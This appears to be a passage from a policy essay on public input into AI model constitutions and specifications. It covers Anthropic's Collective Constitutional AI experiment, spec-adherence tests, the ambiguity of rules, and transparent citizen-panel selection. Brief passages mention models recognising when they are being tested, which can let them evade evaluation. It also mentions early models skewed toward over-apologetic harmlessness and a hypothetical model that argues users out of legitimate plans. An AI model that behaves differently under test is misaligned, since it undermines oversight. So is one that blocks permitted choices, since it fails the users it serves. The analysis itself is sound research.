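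The resulting public constitution had 75 principles, and Anthropic's own had 58. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (Anthropic, 2023) prints both texts. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public's text put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

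### Two models and one new principle

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle. The developer uses many of these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Researchers trained two small models this way, one with the public's principles (the Public model) and one with Anthropic's (the Standard model), using the same data, settings and number of training steps. Any systematic difference between the two should therefore come from the principles.

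Two episodes from the training show that a model's behaviour depends on more than the text of its constitution. The team used the same collection of prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. A principle without relevant prompts can hardly affect the model, even though everyone can read it in the constitution. Also, the first versions of both models were so skewed towards harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful responses. The engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, which changed the models considerably without any change to either constitution.

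The finished models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the Public model scored 72.3% and the Standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was notably large for disability. Anthropic's post reported no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the two models. The later paper reports that the Standard model rated 22 points higher on harmlessness, on a scale like the one used for chess players, and calls the difference only just significant.

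The oddest result came from a survey-based test of political opinion, in which the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the Standard model's were. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality. So the model may have resembled the public less because it was doing what the public asked, and someone judging it by responsiveness alone would have rated it lower.

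Neither the post nor the paper directly tests whether the Public model followed its 75 principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer indirect evidence. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the Standard model declined to answer. The Public model's answer is consistent with the public's emphasis on facts, but it doesn't show whether the model followed each principle.

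Customers did not get the experimental model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published with the models in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the public process to Claude's constitution. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic credits it with reducing stereotype bias. Most of the constitution's other principles were the ones the company had published in May 2023. An outsider can trace the new principle from three statements on Polis to a merged sentence to a released product, which isn't possible with most public consultations. But Anthropic decided to include this principle and leave out the others from the public process, and hardly anyone would have objected to the one it included.

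### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Anthropic also sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. The acknowledgements name fifteen outside reviewers, and the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that two of them are Catholic clergy. Anthropic's account of the writing mentions no representative sample or public vote. The company has asked the public about other things, including what 81,000 Claude users wanted from AI. OpenAI has studied public views of its Model Spec in a project called "collective alignment".

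Anthropic trained a model on the text before officially publishing it. Late in 2025, as Willison recounts, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. Anthropic published the text the following January. A panel that relied on the company's website to see how its rules were being used would have been some months behind.

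The new format would also make a panel's contribution harder to trace. Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating Claude's judgement to giving it strict rules, so the persuasion panel's short rules might become one consideration among many. Claude generates some of the training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers, so one model's interpretation of the constitution influences how later models are trained. Separate company guidelines fill in the details and may reflect commercial, legal or reputational concerns. Anthropic means them to be consistent with the constitution, but someone comparing the panel's text only with the constitution would miss a change made in the guidelines. The constitution also does not fully cover some specialised models, so a firm that used one to sell pensions might be outside the panel's rules altogether.

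### How closely models follow their specifications

Huang and colleagues had no good test of adherence, but developers and academics have built several since. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses the Spec and a short marking guide to score each answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

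In the March 2026 results, the pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest of the six models tested. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test gives a trivial point of style the same weight as a dangerous mistake. The conversations are also simple and everyday, without tricks, so a determined user could presumably get worse behaviour out of the models. The Spec had also changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so some of GPT-4o's failures may have been breaches of rules added after its training.

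In theory the grader needs only the Spec, but Guo and Wolfe found that it marked more accurately when it also had a marking guide, a sentence or two on what compliance means in the particular case. OpenAI's researchers write these guides with the help of AI models and check them by hand. Whoever wrote the guides for a panel's rule would be deciding what the rule means in each case.

Outside researchers have run comparable tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, with each developer's own model judging the answers. It found inconsistencies of up to 20%. Such findings are awkward for a company because they come from its own model. A finding of compliance would be less reassuring than it looks, because a model and a judge from the same company may misread a statement in the same way.

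All these tests assume that the specification gives a clear answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. For example, a manager asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. They put more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve leading models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

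They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, reasoning that if models trained on the same document disagree, the document may be at fault. All five models broke the Spec on 0.7% of the requests where they mostly agreed and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other. For instance, assuming good intentions conflicted with avoiding harm when a request was risky but might have come from a genuine researcher.

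The 9.7% depends on a majority vote among three AI judges. If one judge's objection is enough, it rises to 49.4%. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disputes they examined to different interpretations rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 passed the course because it found nothing false in it, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. A human panel could easily have split the same way.

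Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic, a competitor, although they chose OpenAI's document because it was then the only detailed one in public. The general finding is still convincing, partly because Askell and colleagues expect Claude's constitution to be unclear or even contradictory in places. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that when principles conflict or give too little guidance, the people and algorithms that rank answers during training must decide, which gives them considerable discretion.

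### One rule, two models

The persuasion panel decided that the model may argue against a plan that puts someone's life or savings at risk, as long as it does so openly. The members voted with the man with the heart condition and the woman with the online admirer in mind. The company's engineers now have to train the model for millions of conversations that the members never imagined.

Two engineers read the rule carefully and interpret it differently, and the wording supports both interpretations. One reads it narrowly. She thinks "at risk" means likely to come to serious harm through a mistake or deception, and that "may argue" means making the case once. Her colleague thinks the rule covers any plan that could kill people or lose them most of their money, and that the model may keep arguing for as long as the plan stands.

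| The user | Model trained on the narrow reading | Model trained on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has stopped taking his heart medicine because of a video | Argues once, then answers his questions | Argues, and returns to the subject the next time he mentions his health |
| Is about to send her savings to someone she met online | Argues against it | Argues against it, repeatedly |
| Is putting her savings into a restaurant | Helps with the business plan and mentions the risks | Tries to talk her out of it |
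| Plans to climb a dangerous mountain alone in winter | Gives safety advice | Tries to talk him out of it |

The company could truthfully announce that either model follows the citizens' rule. Testing would not settle which reading is correct, because the marking guide also depends on choosing between the broad and narrow readings. Suppose the two readings call for the same behaviour in 60 of 100 test conversations. A model that follows the broad reading perfectly would score 100% under a broad marking guide and 60% under a narrow one.

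The panel could prevent much of this by deciding cases as well as principles. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, so that they can see what an abstract principle does in practice, and asking them to judge particular cases. The persuasion panel could spend one of its evenings judging 30 conversations, including the restaurant one, and its verdicts could go straight into the marking guide. The company could also train two small models, as Anthropic did in 2023, and let the members talk to both before the final vote. New cases would still arise after the panel ended, but there would be fewer of them, and whoever decided them could use the panel's verdicts as a guide.

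### Finding the fault

Suppose the company released the model trained on the broad reading, and the cook complains that it talked her out of her restaurant. Four explanations are possible. The panel's text may require or permit this behaviour. The text may have meant something else, and the company's writers, raters or graders misread it. They may have read it correctly, but the training failed to produce what they intended. Or the model may have behaved well at first and changed with a later update. Working out which explanation is correct is the attribution problem, the technical side of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

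An investigator with full access could narrow down the cause. She would first show the conversation, with the company's name removed, to several people who know only the panel's text, and ask them whether the model broke the rule. If they split, the text is ambiguous and she should look for whoever chose between the readings. If they agree that it broke the rule, she would compare the panel's text with the specification, the company's guidelines and the marking guide to find where the meaning changed. If all of these keep the panel's meaning, she would suspect the training. She would also put the cook's request to earlier versions of the model, several times each because answers vary, and with both the old and new system prompts. If the answers changed sharply between two dated versions, that would suggest an update was the cause.

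She might well find more than one cause. A vague rule may have done no harm until an engineer gave the data on financial safety more weight, much as Anthropic's engineers changed their models in 2023 by adjusting the weight on harmlessness. In that case both caused the cook's conversation, since either one alone would have been harmless. The panel should answer for leaving the rule vague, and the company for changing the weight without checking how that would change the rule's effect.

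The cleanest test would be to train the model again with only the panel's rule changed. This is feasible with a small model, but few people outside the company could do it. Anthropic doubted that its own team would have managed the 2023 training without working very closely with the method's original developers. Outside evaluators can hold thousands of conversations with a released model and establish that it behaves badly, but they need records that only the company has to learn why. They may also miss the bad behaviour because, as Chan points out, a manipulated user may not realise what has happened, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

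The company also has an incentive to keep rules vague. Chan worries that pressure to publish adherence scores could lead developers to write vaguely about the behaviours they find hard to instil, since a model can hardly break a rule that permits nearly everything. If a panel's rule is vague enough, the company can also train the model it wanted anyway, report excellent compliance and refer the cook to the panel of 100 citizens.

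Recording the members' reasons would make that harder. Suppose they had written that they put savings beside life because swindlers trick people into handing over money. The restaurant would then fall outside the rule, since nobody is deceiving the cook, and the engineer who read the rule broadly would have been wrong. If they had written instead that losing everything ruins people however it happens, the engineer would have been right, and the cook's complaint would be against the panel.

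## Public reason-giving by the panel

A panel's published report can easily leave out the reasons for its decisions. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI and agreed on 20 proposals, including a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The members watched an editor adjust the wording on a large screen, and the final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), prints the text exactly as they approved it. But the report gives no reasons for the tax, no alternatives and no vote count, so the head of an AI firm who opposed the tax would find no argument in it to respond to.

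On the third day, each working group had to give reasons for choosing the five issues it considered most important. But people who have spent days together can justify a decision to one another in a few words, because they heard the same witnesses and remember the same stories. Outsiders need the reasons written out, and some assurance that these are the members' actual reasons.

### What a reasoned report contains

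Oregon has the longest experience of asking panels to write for outsiders. Before some statewide votes, its Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 voters chosen by lot, who spend four or five days questioning campaigners and experts about one ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the page as setting out the most important facts and the strongest accurate arguments on each side. Oregon's statements also show how many members supported and opposed the measure at the end.

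Oregon's panels advise voters, who then decide. The persuasion panel would write the rules itself, so it owes the public a fuller explanation. It should publish its decision and the votes, its reasons, the evidence it relied on, the alternatives it rejected and the losing side's arguments. A critic could then check whether the panel considered her idea, and ask for a review if some of the evidence turned out to be wrong.

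The panel should also count how many members support each reason for a rule, because people can support the same rule for different reasons. Suppose that 40 of the 71 members who voted for the rule on life and savings were thinking of swindles and mistakes, while the other 31 thought that losing everything ruins people however it happens. Neither reason has a majority among the 100 members, and a report that gave only the first would misrepresent 31 people. The count also helps the cook who wants to put her savings into a restaurant. Only the 31 would want the model to argue with her. The 40 see no deception in her case, and the 29 who voted against the rule don't want the model to argue with anyone. So 69 members would oppose the model arguing with her, which the vote of 71 to 29 doesn't show.

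An entry for this rule might read as follows. The evidence in it is invented, like the panel.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | The model may argue against a plan that puts someone's life or savings at risk, but it must be open about doing so. |
| Votes | For: 71. Against: 29. |
| Grounds | Forty of us want this rule because people who have fallen for a swindle, or got a fact badly wrong, cannot judge the danger they are in. Thirty-one of us think that losing everything ruins people however it happens. |
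| Test case | Should the model argue against putting savings into a restaurant? Yes: 31. No: 69. |
| Evidence | A bank's fraud team told us that victims rarely ask anyone before they pay. A psychologist told us that repeated warnings make some people stop listening. Nobody could tell us how often the model mistakes an honest plan for a fraud. |
| Alternatives rejected | Staying silent unless the user asks, because the people in most danger don't ask. Arguing until the user gives in, because that is pressure. |
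| Minority view | Adults have the right to ruin themselves. The model should state its concern once and drop the subject. It will sometimes be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake with thousands of people. |

The engineer who thought the model could keep arguing for as long as the plan stood would have had to reconsider if he had read this entry. No entry will cover everything, and this one doesn't settle whether the model may raise the subject again a week later. But in it the panel admits that it never learned how often the model is wrong about fraud, which gives critics a specific gap to challenge.

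Either the minority or the whole panel could write the minority view. In Oregon's first year, the members on each side wrote their own arguments, and in later years the whole panel worked on both sets together. Joint drafting lets members correct the other side's errors, but it also lets 71 people tone down what 29 want to say. The persuasion panel could let the 29 write their own section and let the majority add a factual correction below it.

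### Who may question the panel

Theorists disagree about how much discursive accountability demands. Goodin, whom Vandamme quotes, says public officials typically satisfy it by showing that they acted within their powers and gave some legitimate reason. The entry above would pass that test as soon as it was published, even if nobody ever questioned the panel. Mansbridge wants a two-way exchange in which representatives explain themselves, especially where they have departed from what people wanted, and listen to the response.

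Dryzek and Niemeyer argue in *Discursive Representation* (2008) that someone who represents a viewpoint, rather than individuals, remains accountable to it by continuing to explain herself in terms that make sense to those who hold it, even after she has changed her mind. Suppose a panel member arrived thinking that the model should leave adults alone, and then voted for the rule. She could tell people who still hold her earlier view that a man who has been lied to about his medicine isn't choosing freely. They may not agree, but they would recognise the argument as addressed to them.

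An exchange of reasons requires someone who can question the panel. Vandamme suggests that members could have a collective duty to give reasons for their decisions, and that journalists could interview them or a spokesperson. He favours collective answers partly because requiring members to appear in public would deter many people from serving. He cites Mansbridge's figure that 40% of US citizens say they fear speaking in front of an audience, and the share is probably higher among disadvantaged groups.

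The persuasion panel could take written questions from anyone for three months after publication. The organisers would group similar questions, and ten members drawn from both sides of the vote would have to reply to each group, saying whether the panel had considered the point and, if so, why it rejected it. "We never thought of that" should be an acceptable reply, because it shows that the matter is still open. Questions about the training would go to the company, which has its own duty to respond.

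Anyone could take part in this, including users in Kenya or Brazil who had no chance of selection. Goodin emphasizes this advantage, writing that with discursive accountability "the problem of political boundaries disappears." That is too optimistic if the report is only in English and nobody in Nairobi has heard of it, but elections don't give foreigners even a formal opportunity to take part.

### Reasons without penalties

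One objection is that a panel with no penalty to fear can ignore its critics. Vandamme cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that elections also involve giving reasons, but that politicians have an incentive to take the public's replies seriously because they face another election. A panel's ten respondents could send polite, empty answers. Members could also invent reasons. A member who voted for looser advertising rules in the hope of a job will give a different reason, such as that adults can make up their own minds about adverts.

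Public disapproval, the penalty usually cited, is weak for members whom nobody will recognise. But if an assembly completely neglected foreigners or future generations, to take Vandamme's example, and spokespeople for those groups shamed it in public, the criticism would also reach the organisers, who want to run more panels, and a company that hoped to boast about this one.

Invented reasons still have some use, because others can hold members to the reasons they give. If a member says that adults can make up their own minds, others can ask why she voted to let the model argue with an adult about his medicine. She must then explain how the cases differ or concede the point. This check is limited, since a clever member can usually find a respectable reason for a moderately corrupt vote. A panel can make invention harder by having each member write down a reason, in a sentence or two, before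 seeing any draft of the report. The organisers could then publish these reasons without names.

### What readers do with a panel's statement

Critics can only challenge reasons they have read. Most of the evidence on this comes from the Oregon reviews, and much of it from researchers with a stake in the idea. Gastil, a communication scholar at Penn State University, proposed citizen review boards in a book before Oregon tried them, and he co-authored most of the studies.

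The largest study pools survey experiments with 10,872 voters on 13 reviews held in five US states between 2010 and 2018. In the month before each election, Gastil and colleagues gave some voters the panel's statement and gave others the state's official guide or nothing, then asked all of them true-or-false questions about the measure.

| Comparison | Ballot measures | Correct without the statement | Correct with the statement |
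|---|---|---|---|
| Statement against no statement | 13 | 44% | About 60% |
| Statement alone against official guide alone | 6 | 44% | 50% |
| Statement plus official guide against guide alone | 5 | 49% | About 60% |

The first row may overstate the statements' effect. Gastil and colleagues also report an overall gain of about 10 percentage points, which fits better with their small average effect of 0.18 standard deviations. Still, readers became better informed about 12 of the 13 measures, and Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. Readers did worse than non-readers on three of the 69 claims with enough respondents to test, but none of these three differences remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

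The measure with no gain in knowledge was the first to be reviewed, in 2010. It proposed longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail for repeat drunk drivers, and between 67% and 73% of voters supported it in September. The panel heard about consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered, and opposed it by 21 votes to 3. Gastil, summarising *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, a paper he wrote with Knobloch and colleagues, reports that reading the panel's statement doubled the number of voters at least leaning against the measure. The measure still passed. He also reports a gain in knowledge, which the later pooled analysis did not find. If the later analysis is right, the statement changed many people's votes without making them better informed, and they may have been following the panel's verdict.

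A panel's verdict can change people's opinions even when no reasons are given. Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021), in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, told online participants how a panel's support for various policies had changed over three days of study, without giving any arguments. When the 99 people in the pilot learned that the panel's support for a savings account for every newborn American had dropped from 43% to 13%, their own support fell from 70% to 47%. They also moved towards the panel on the minimum wage and immigration, but not significantly on foreign aid. The pilot asked the same people the same questions twice within a few minutes, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Three of the four later studies provide a check on this because they compared separate groups. Across the whole series, opinion shifted on several policies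 but not on all.

Sloman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ingham and Levin (2018), who told people that most members of a panel favoured a rule on legislative approval for tax increases. This moved opinion about as much as telling people what the political parties preferred. Some people may therefore use a panel much as they use a party label, to avoid thinking about the issue. A review of the Oregon-style experiments, however, found that seeing the panel's vote count did not by itself predict a change in readers' judgements. The two results may be compatible, because Oregon's readers had a page of facts and arguments, while participants in the tax experiment had only the panel's result. If so, a company that announced only that 100 citizens had approved its rules could win support through the blind deference that Lafont criticises.

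Most of Oregon's ballot measures were technical, but Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, in *Scaling up Deliberation* (2020), chose a moral question, whether Ireland should remove the offence of blasphemy from its constitution. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians had voted on it in 2013, with 61% for removal and 38% against. Before the referendum of October 2018, the researchers cut the convention's 39-page report to one page in the Oregon style. All 13 convention members who replied to a request to check the summary approved it.

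The researchers divided 776 volunteers at random into four groups. One saw nothing from the convention, one its key findings, one the arguments for and against, and one both. Compared with the first group, readers of the key findings did better on three of six factual questions. The arguments seemed to hurt, because readers who saw them did worse on four of the six questions than readers who saw only the key findings. Suiter and colleagues suspect that opposing views confuse people or make them cling to what they already believe. Another explanation for part of the result is that most of the answers were in the key findings, which the group shown only the arguments never saw.

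Only the group that read both parts reported more compassion and sympathy when thinking about how blasphemy might affect people whose lives were very different from their own. For a panel on values, that may justify some loss of factual recall. It is also a reason to print the minority view in full, clearly separated from the facts.

Readers apparently don't need to trust a panel to learn from it. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, surveyed people in California, Massachusetts and Oregon and found that 25% would trust such panels to decide on the public's behalf and 39% would not. In California they varied whether the description of the panel mentioned the lottery, the four days of work, the campaigners from both sides and the independent experts. None of these details raised trust, and mentioning the campaigners may have lowered it. The panels' statements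 still informed and swayed voters, largely regardless of trust. The persuasion panel should probably keep its account of its own fairness short and use the rest of the page to explain its reasons.

In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025), Ársælsson and Gastil reanalysed the 13 Oregon-style experiments and found slightly smaller gains for Asian, Black and Hispanic readers than for white ones. For example, reading a statement raised the share of confident, correct answers by about 10 percentage points among white readers and 7 among Hispanic readers. The gain did not vary by education or sex. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that members of minorities may doubt that a panel of two dozen people, with perhaps one or two like themselves, has understood their concerns. They did not test this directly. If they are right, a British panel's reasons might meet more resistance in Nigeria than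 in Britain.

All these experiments showed people the text, which seldom happens in real life. Gastil reports that over 40% of Oregon's voters became familiar with the 2010 review and that most of these said they had read the statement. But these figures come from telephone surveys, which had response rates of 9% in 2010 and 4% in 2012, according to *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a presentation on the Oregon legislature's website. People who answer phone surveys about politics are probably also more likely to read voter pamphlets.

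If 30% of voters read the statement as well as the official guide, and each gained the 11 points in the table's last row, correct answers across the electorate would rise by 0.30 × 11, or 3.3 points. If one chatbot user in a hundred found the persuasion panel's report, the same gain per reader would raise the average by 0.11 points. The company could raise it much more by linking to the relevant entry whenever the model argues with someone under the rule. The cook would then see the vote on restaurants while she still had a complaint to make.

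None of these studies had readers look for a weak argument in a panel's reasons, or tracked what happened when they found one. There is decent evidence that people learn from a panel's statement and some evidence that they follow it, but very little on whether they use it to hold the panel to account.

### Reasons for other countries and other faiths

A sincere reason can still mean nothing to someone who has to live with the rule. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that, on the most basic political questions, people should justify the use of public power with reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion. Only some of the arguments in the Irish statement pass this test. Believers and atheists can both accept that a criminal offence needs clearer wording than the courts had found in the constitution. But few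 people who don't already agree will be persuaded by the claim that "Religion has no place in the constitution of a modern state", or by the opposing claim that religion is sacred and needs constitutional protection.

Rawls was writing about citizens who share a state and its institutions, and users of one chatbot share much less. The Swiss assembly wanted AI policy to respect "Swiss values", including neutrality and diplomacy. That is a reasonable request to make of a Swiss federal office, but Swiss values would be a poor justification for what a model tells a user in Jakarta. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore expects views on AI itself to differ by region, with more emphasis on individual privacy in the West and more on development and national control of data in Africa and India.

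The persuasion panel's rule would soon affect religious users. For example, a woman might want to give most of her savings to her church, and a man with diabetes might intend to fast during Ramadan. Thirty-one members would have the model argue with the woman, because she loses the money whether or not anyone is deceiving her. The other 40 who voted for the rule would first have to decide whether anyone is. She could be expected to accept their reason if the pastor has lied about where the money goes, but not if they think she is deceived simply because they consider her religion false. The model could tell the man about the medical danger and mention that many Muslim authorities exempt the sick from fasting, without taking a position on whether fasting is worthwhile.

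Requiring reasons that everyone can accept can make the panel's report less honest. A member who voted for the rule because she believes that life belongs to God would have to give a reason that isn't hers. In public debate, Lafont would let citizens argue from whatever convictions they have, provided they are prepared to answer objections based on everyone's freedom and equality. The panel could therefore print the member's real reason and require a reply to an atheist who asks why that reason should bind him. That seems better than pretending all 71 members voted on secular grounds, though it makes the report longer.

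The Swiss members approved only the French wording of their proposals, so the English translation has no formal standing. A company that trains one model for many languages would need to say which text governs, and should have bilingual members check the others. If a translator rendered "savings" with a word that covers any money, the model could argue with people about small purchases such as lottery tickets.

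### Reasons written by a language model

Drafting all this by hand is slow, and a language model could turn 60 hours of transcripts into a fluent report overnight. But it might credit the members with better reasons than they had. If several of them voted for the rule after a woman described how her father lost his house to a man he had met online, a model might write that the panel had "balanced personal autonomy against the prevention of serious harm". Although nobody said that, tired members may well approve it on the last afternoon because it sounds like what a panel ought to have thought.

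*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines designs in which a language model writes several statements on behalf of a group, predicts how each participant would rate them, and uses those predictions to choose one. If a panel used such a system to write its reasons, the system would select the justification that members were likely to find most agreeable, which might not be the one that explains their votes. Revel and Pénigaud think these tools can help a group discover common ground and disagreements it had missed. They warn against letting the output bind anyone or using it to rationalise a political decision afterwards, and a panel that used such a tool to write its report on binding rules would risk doing both.

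The drafting model would also have its own leanings. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. The model might therefore present one panel member's religious reason less forcefully than another's argument from personal freedom. If the model belonged to the company that commissioned the panel, it would also be writing the official justification for rules on that company's products.

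Landemore nonetheless supports using models for a quick worldwide consultation, followed by slower deliberation in which people check and correct the models' justifications. She notes that several models in dialogue might leave a record of positions taken and abandoned, whereas a single model would leave one draft and one set of reasons. A few companies would still control all the models. In her view, legitimacy ultimately depends on justifications that people can relate to and evaluate.

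The Swiss members deliberated without AI and said so with some pride. A larger panel with more to write could use a model for routine work, such as sorting the evidence or finding where a witness said something, but not to write the grounds or the minority view. If the panel did let a model draft the grounds, the organisers could check the draft against the one-sentence reasons that members had already written and mark every ground that no member had given. The panel would then have to strike out each marked ground or vote on it.

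The same problem arises when the cook asks the chatbot why it argued with her. It will answer in its own words, possibly more persuasively than the panel did, and she can't tell whether any panel member held that view. The company should have the chatbot show her the panel's entry word for word before adding any explanation of its own.

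## Open selection, open evidence and open discussion

A critic who reads the persuasion panel's reasons still has to trust that nobody hand-picked the 100 members, that they heard both sides, and that they argued in the way their report describes. More openness would let her check. Organisers can decide separately whether to make the lottery, the evidence, the discussion and the individual votes public, and the drawbacks of each differ a great deal.

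| What organisers could open | What outsiders could then check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery | Whether each volunteer had the stated chance of a seat | Small, if the published list has no names |
| The evidence | Whether the panel heard only one side | Company secrets come out, or some witnesses stay away |
| The discussion | Whether members considered the objections | Pressure, posturing and silence |
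| Individual votes | Whether members who voted a certain way gained from it | Buyers can check that they got what they paid for |

### Drawing a panel in public

A company has an interest in who sits on its panel. If organisers select the members on a laptop and announce the result, nobody outside can tell whether the draw was fair or the company picked people it favoured.

Organisers begin with quotas, which set the lowest and highest number of members from each group. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

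Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If three-quarters of the volunteers are men and half the seats are for women, women must have a better chance than men. Software can make the chances as equal as the quotas allow. A common method, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), Germany used a fair-selection algorithm to choose its citizens' assembly on nutrition.

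When software picks a panel at random, the public can't watch the choice being made. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proposes that the software instead produce a numbered list of complete panels that all meet the quotas. The organisers publish the list and then draw one number in front of an audience. If there are 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, they can use lottery machines to draw one ball for each digit. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance of being selected by counting the panels that include that person. Organisers in Michigan selected an assembly this way in 2020.

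In a small example, four men and two women volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one man and one woman. The fairest chances are 25% for each man and 50% for each woman. On a list of ten panels, each man should therefore appear two and a half times. Since that is impossible, the software rounds, so two of the men appear three times and the other two appear twice.

| Number | Panel | Number | Panel |
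|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adam, Eve | 5 | Ben, Fay |
| 1 | Adam, Fay | 6 | Carl, Eve |
| 2 | Adam, Eve | 7 | Carl, Fay |
| 3 | Ben, Fay | 8 | Dan, Eve |
| 4 | Ben, Eve | 9 | Dan, Fay |

The public version would replace names with codes, and the organisers would privately tell each volunteer their code. Carl could then see that he is on two of the ten panels, so rounding has lowered his chance of selection by five percentage points. With 100 panels and a second ball, every man could be on exactly 25 of them.

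Flanigan and colleagues prove that for a panel of *k* people and a list of *m* panels, there is always a list that changes nobody's chance of selection by more than *k*/*m*. For the persuasion panel and a list of 1,000 panels, that limit is 100/1,000, or ten percentage points, which would be a large loss. Drawing a fourth ball would allow a list of 10,000 panels and reduce the limit to one point. The losses were much smaller in tests on 11 real pools, where the best list of 1,000 panels lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.21 points.

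The audience can check each volunteer's chance of being chosen, but not whether that chance is justified. If one volunteer appears on 990 of the 1,000 panels, she may be the only person who can fill a scarce quota, or the organisers may have planted her. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that onlookers can't tell which without also checking the software.

### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers can exploit scarce quotas as well. Suppose the organisers of the two-person panel fear that AI enthusiasts will fill it, so they require one member who is keen on AI and one who is wary of it. Only Dan is wary, so he is certain of a seat. Eve and Fay, who are keen, each have a 50% chance of the other, and Adam, Ben and Carl, who are neither, have no chance.

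Fay, who is keen on AI, now claims to be wary. The valid panels become Dan with Eve, and Fay with Adam, Ben or Carl. How much she gains depends on the selection rule.

| Selection rule | Fay | Dan and Eve, each | Adam, Ben and Carl, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin: raise the lowest chance | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Minimax: reduce the highest chance | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Goldilocks: balance the two | 58% | 42% | 19% |
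| Treat all valid panels as equally likely | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain the first two rows. Leximin tries to help the people with the lowest chances, and here it can help Adam, Ben and Carl only by seating Fay with them. In some pools, a well-chosen lie makes a seat certain. Minimax keeps the reward for lying as small as possible, but it can't always remove it. If Adam had claimed to be wary instead of Fay, his chance would have risen from nothing to 50%. Minimax also often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan's own rule, Goldilocks, chooses the chances that minimise

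highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

The first term grows when someone's chance of selection is too high, and the second grows when someone's chance is too low. In most of the real pools tested, Goldilocks came close to the best possible result on both, and rounding to a numbered list worsened the results little or not at all.

The newest method, in the last row of the table, comes from *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). It gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, as if organisers drew names from a hat and started again until a draw met all the quotas. Redrawing like this would take far too long, so the paper's algorithm gets the same result faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real pools. Once the quotas are fixed, only one set of probabilities is correct, so organisers have no room to favour anyone. However, volunteers'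 chances are less equal than under Leximin. De Azevedo and Gölz also prove that the method is about as resistant to lying as any method can be, but the proof concerns how the risk shrinks as pools grow, and it doesn't help with a pool of six.

Attitude to AI is probably the trait that organisers of an AI panel most want to balance. It is also one of the easiest to lie about, because organisers can't check it against a document as they can check age against a passport. They could make lying harder by depositing the quotas with an outside body before sending the invitations, and publishing them only after the volunteers have answered the questions.

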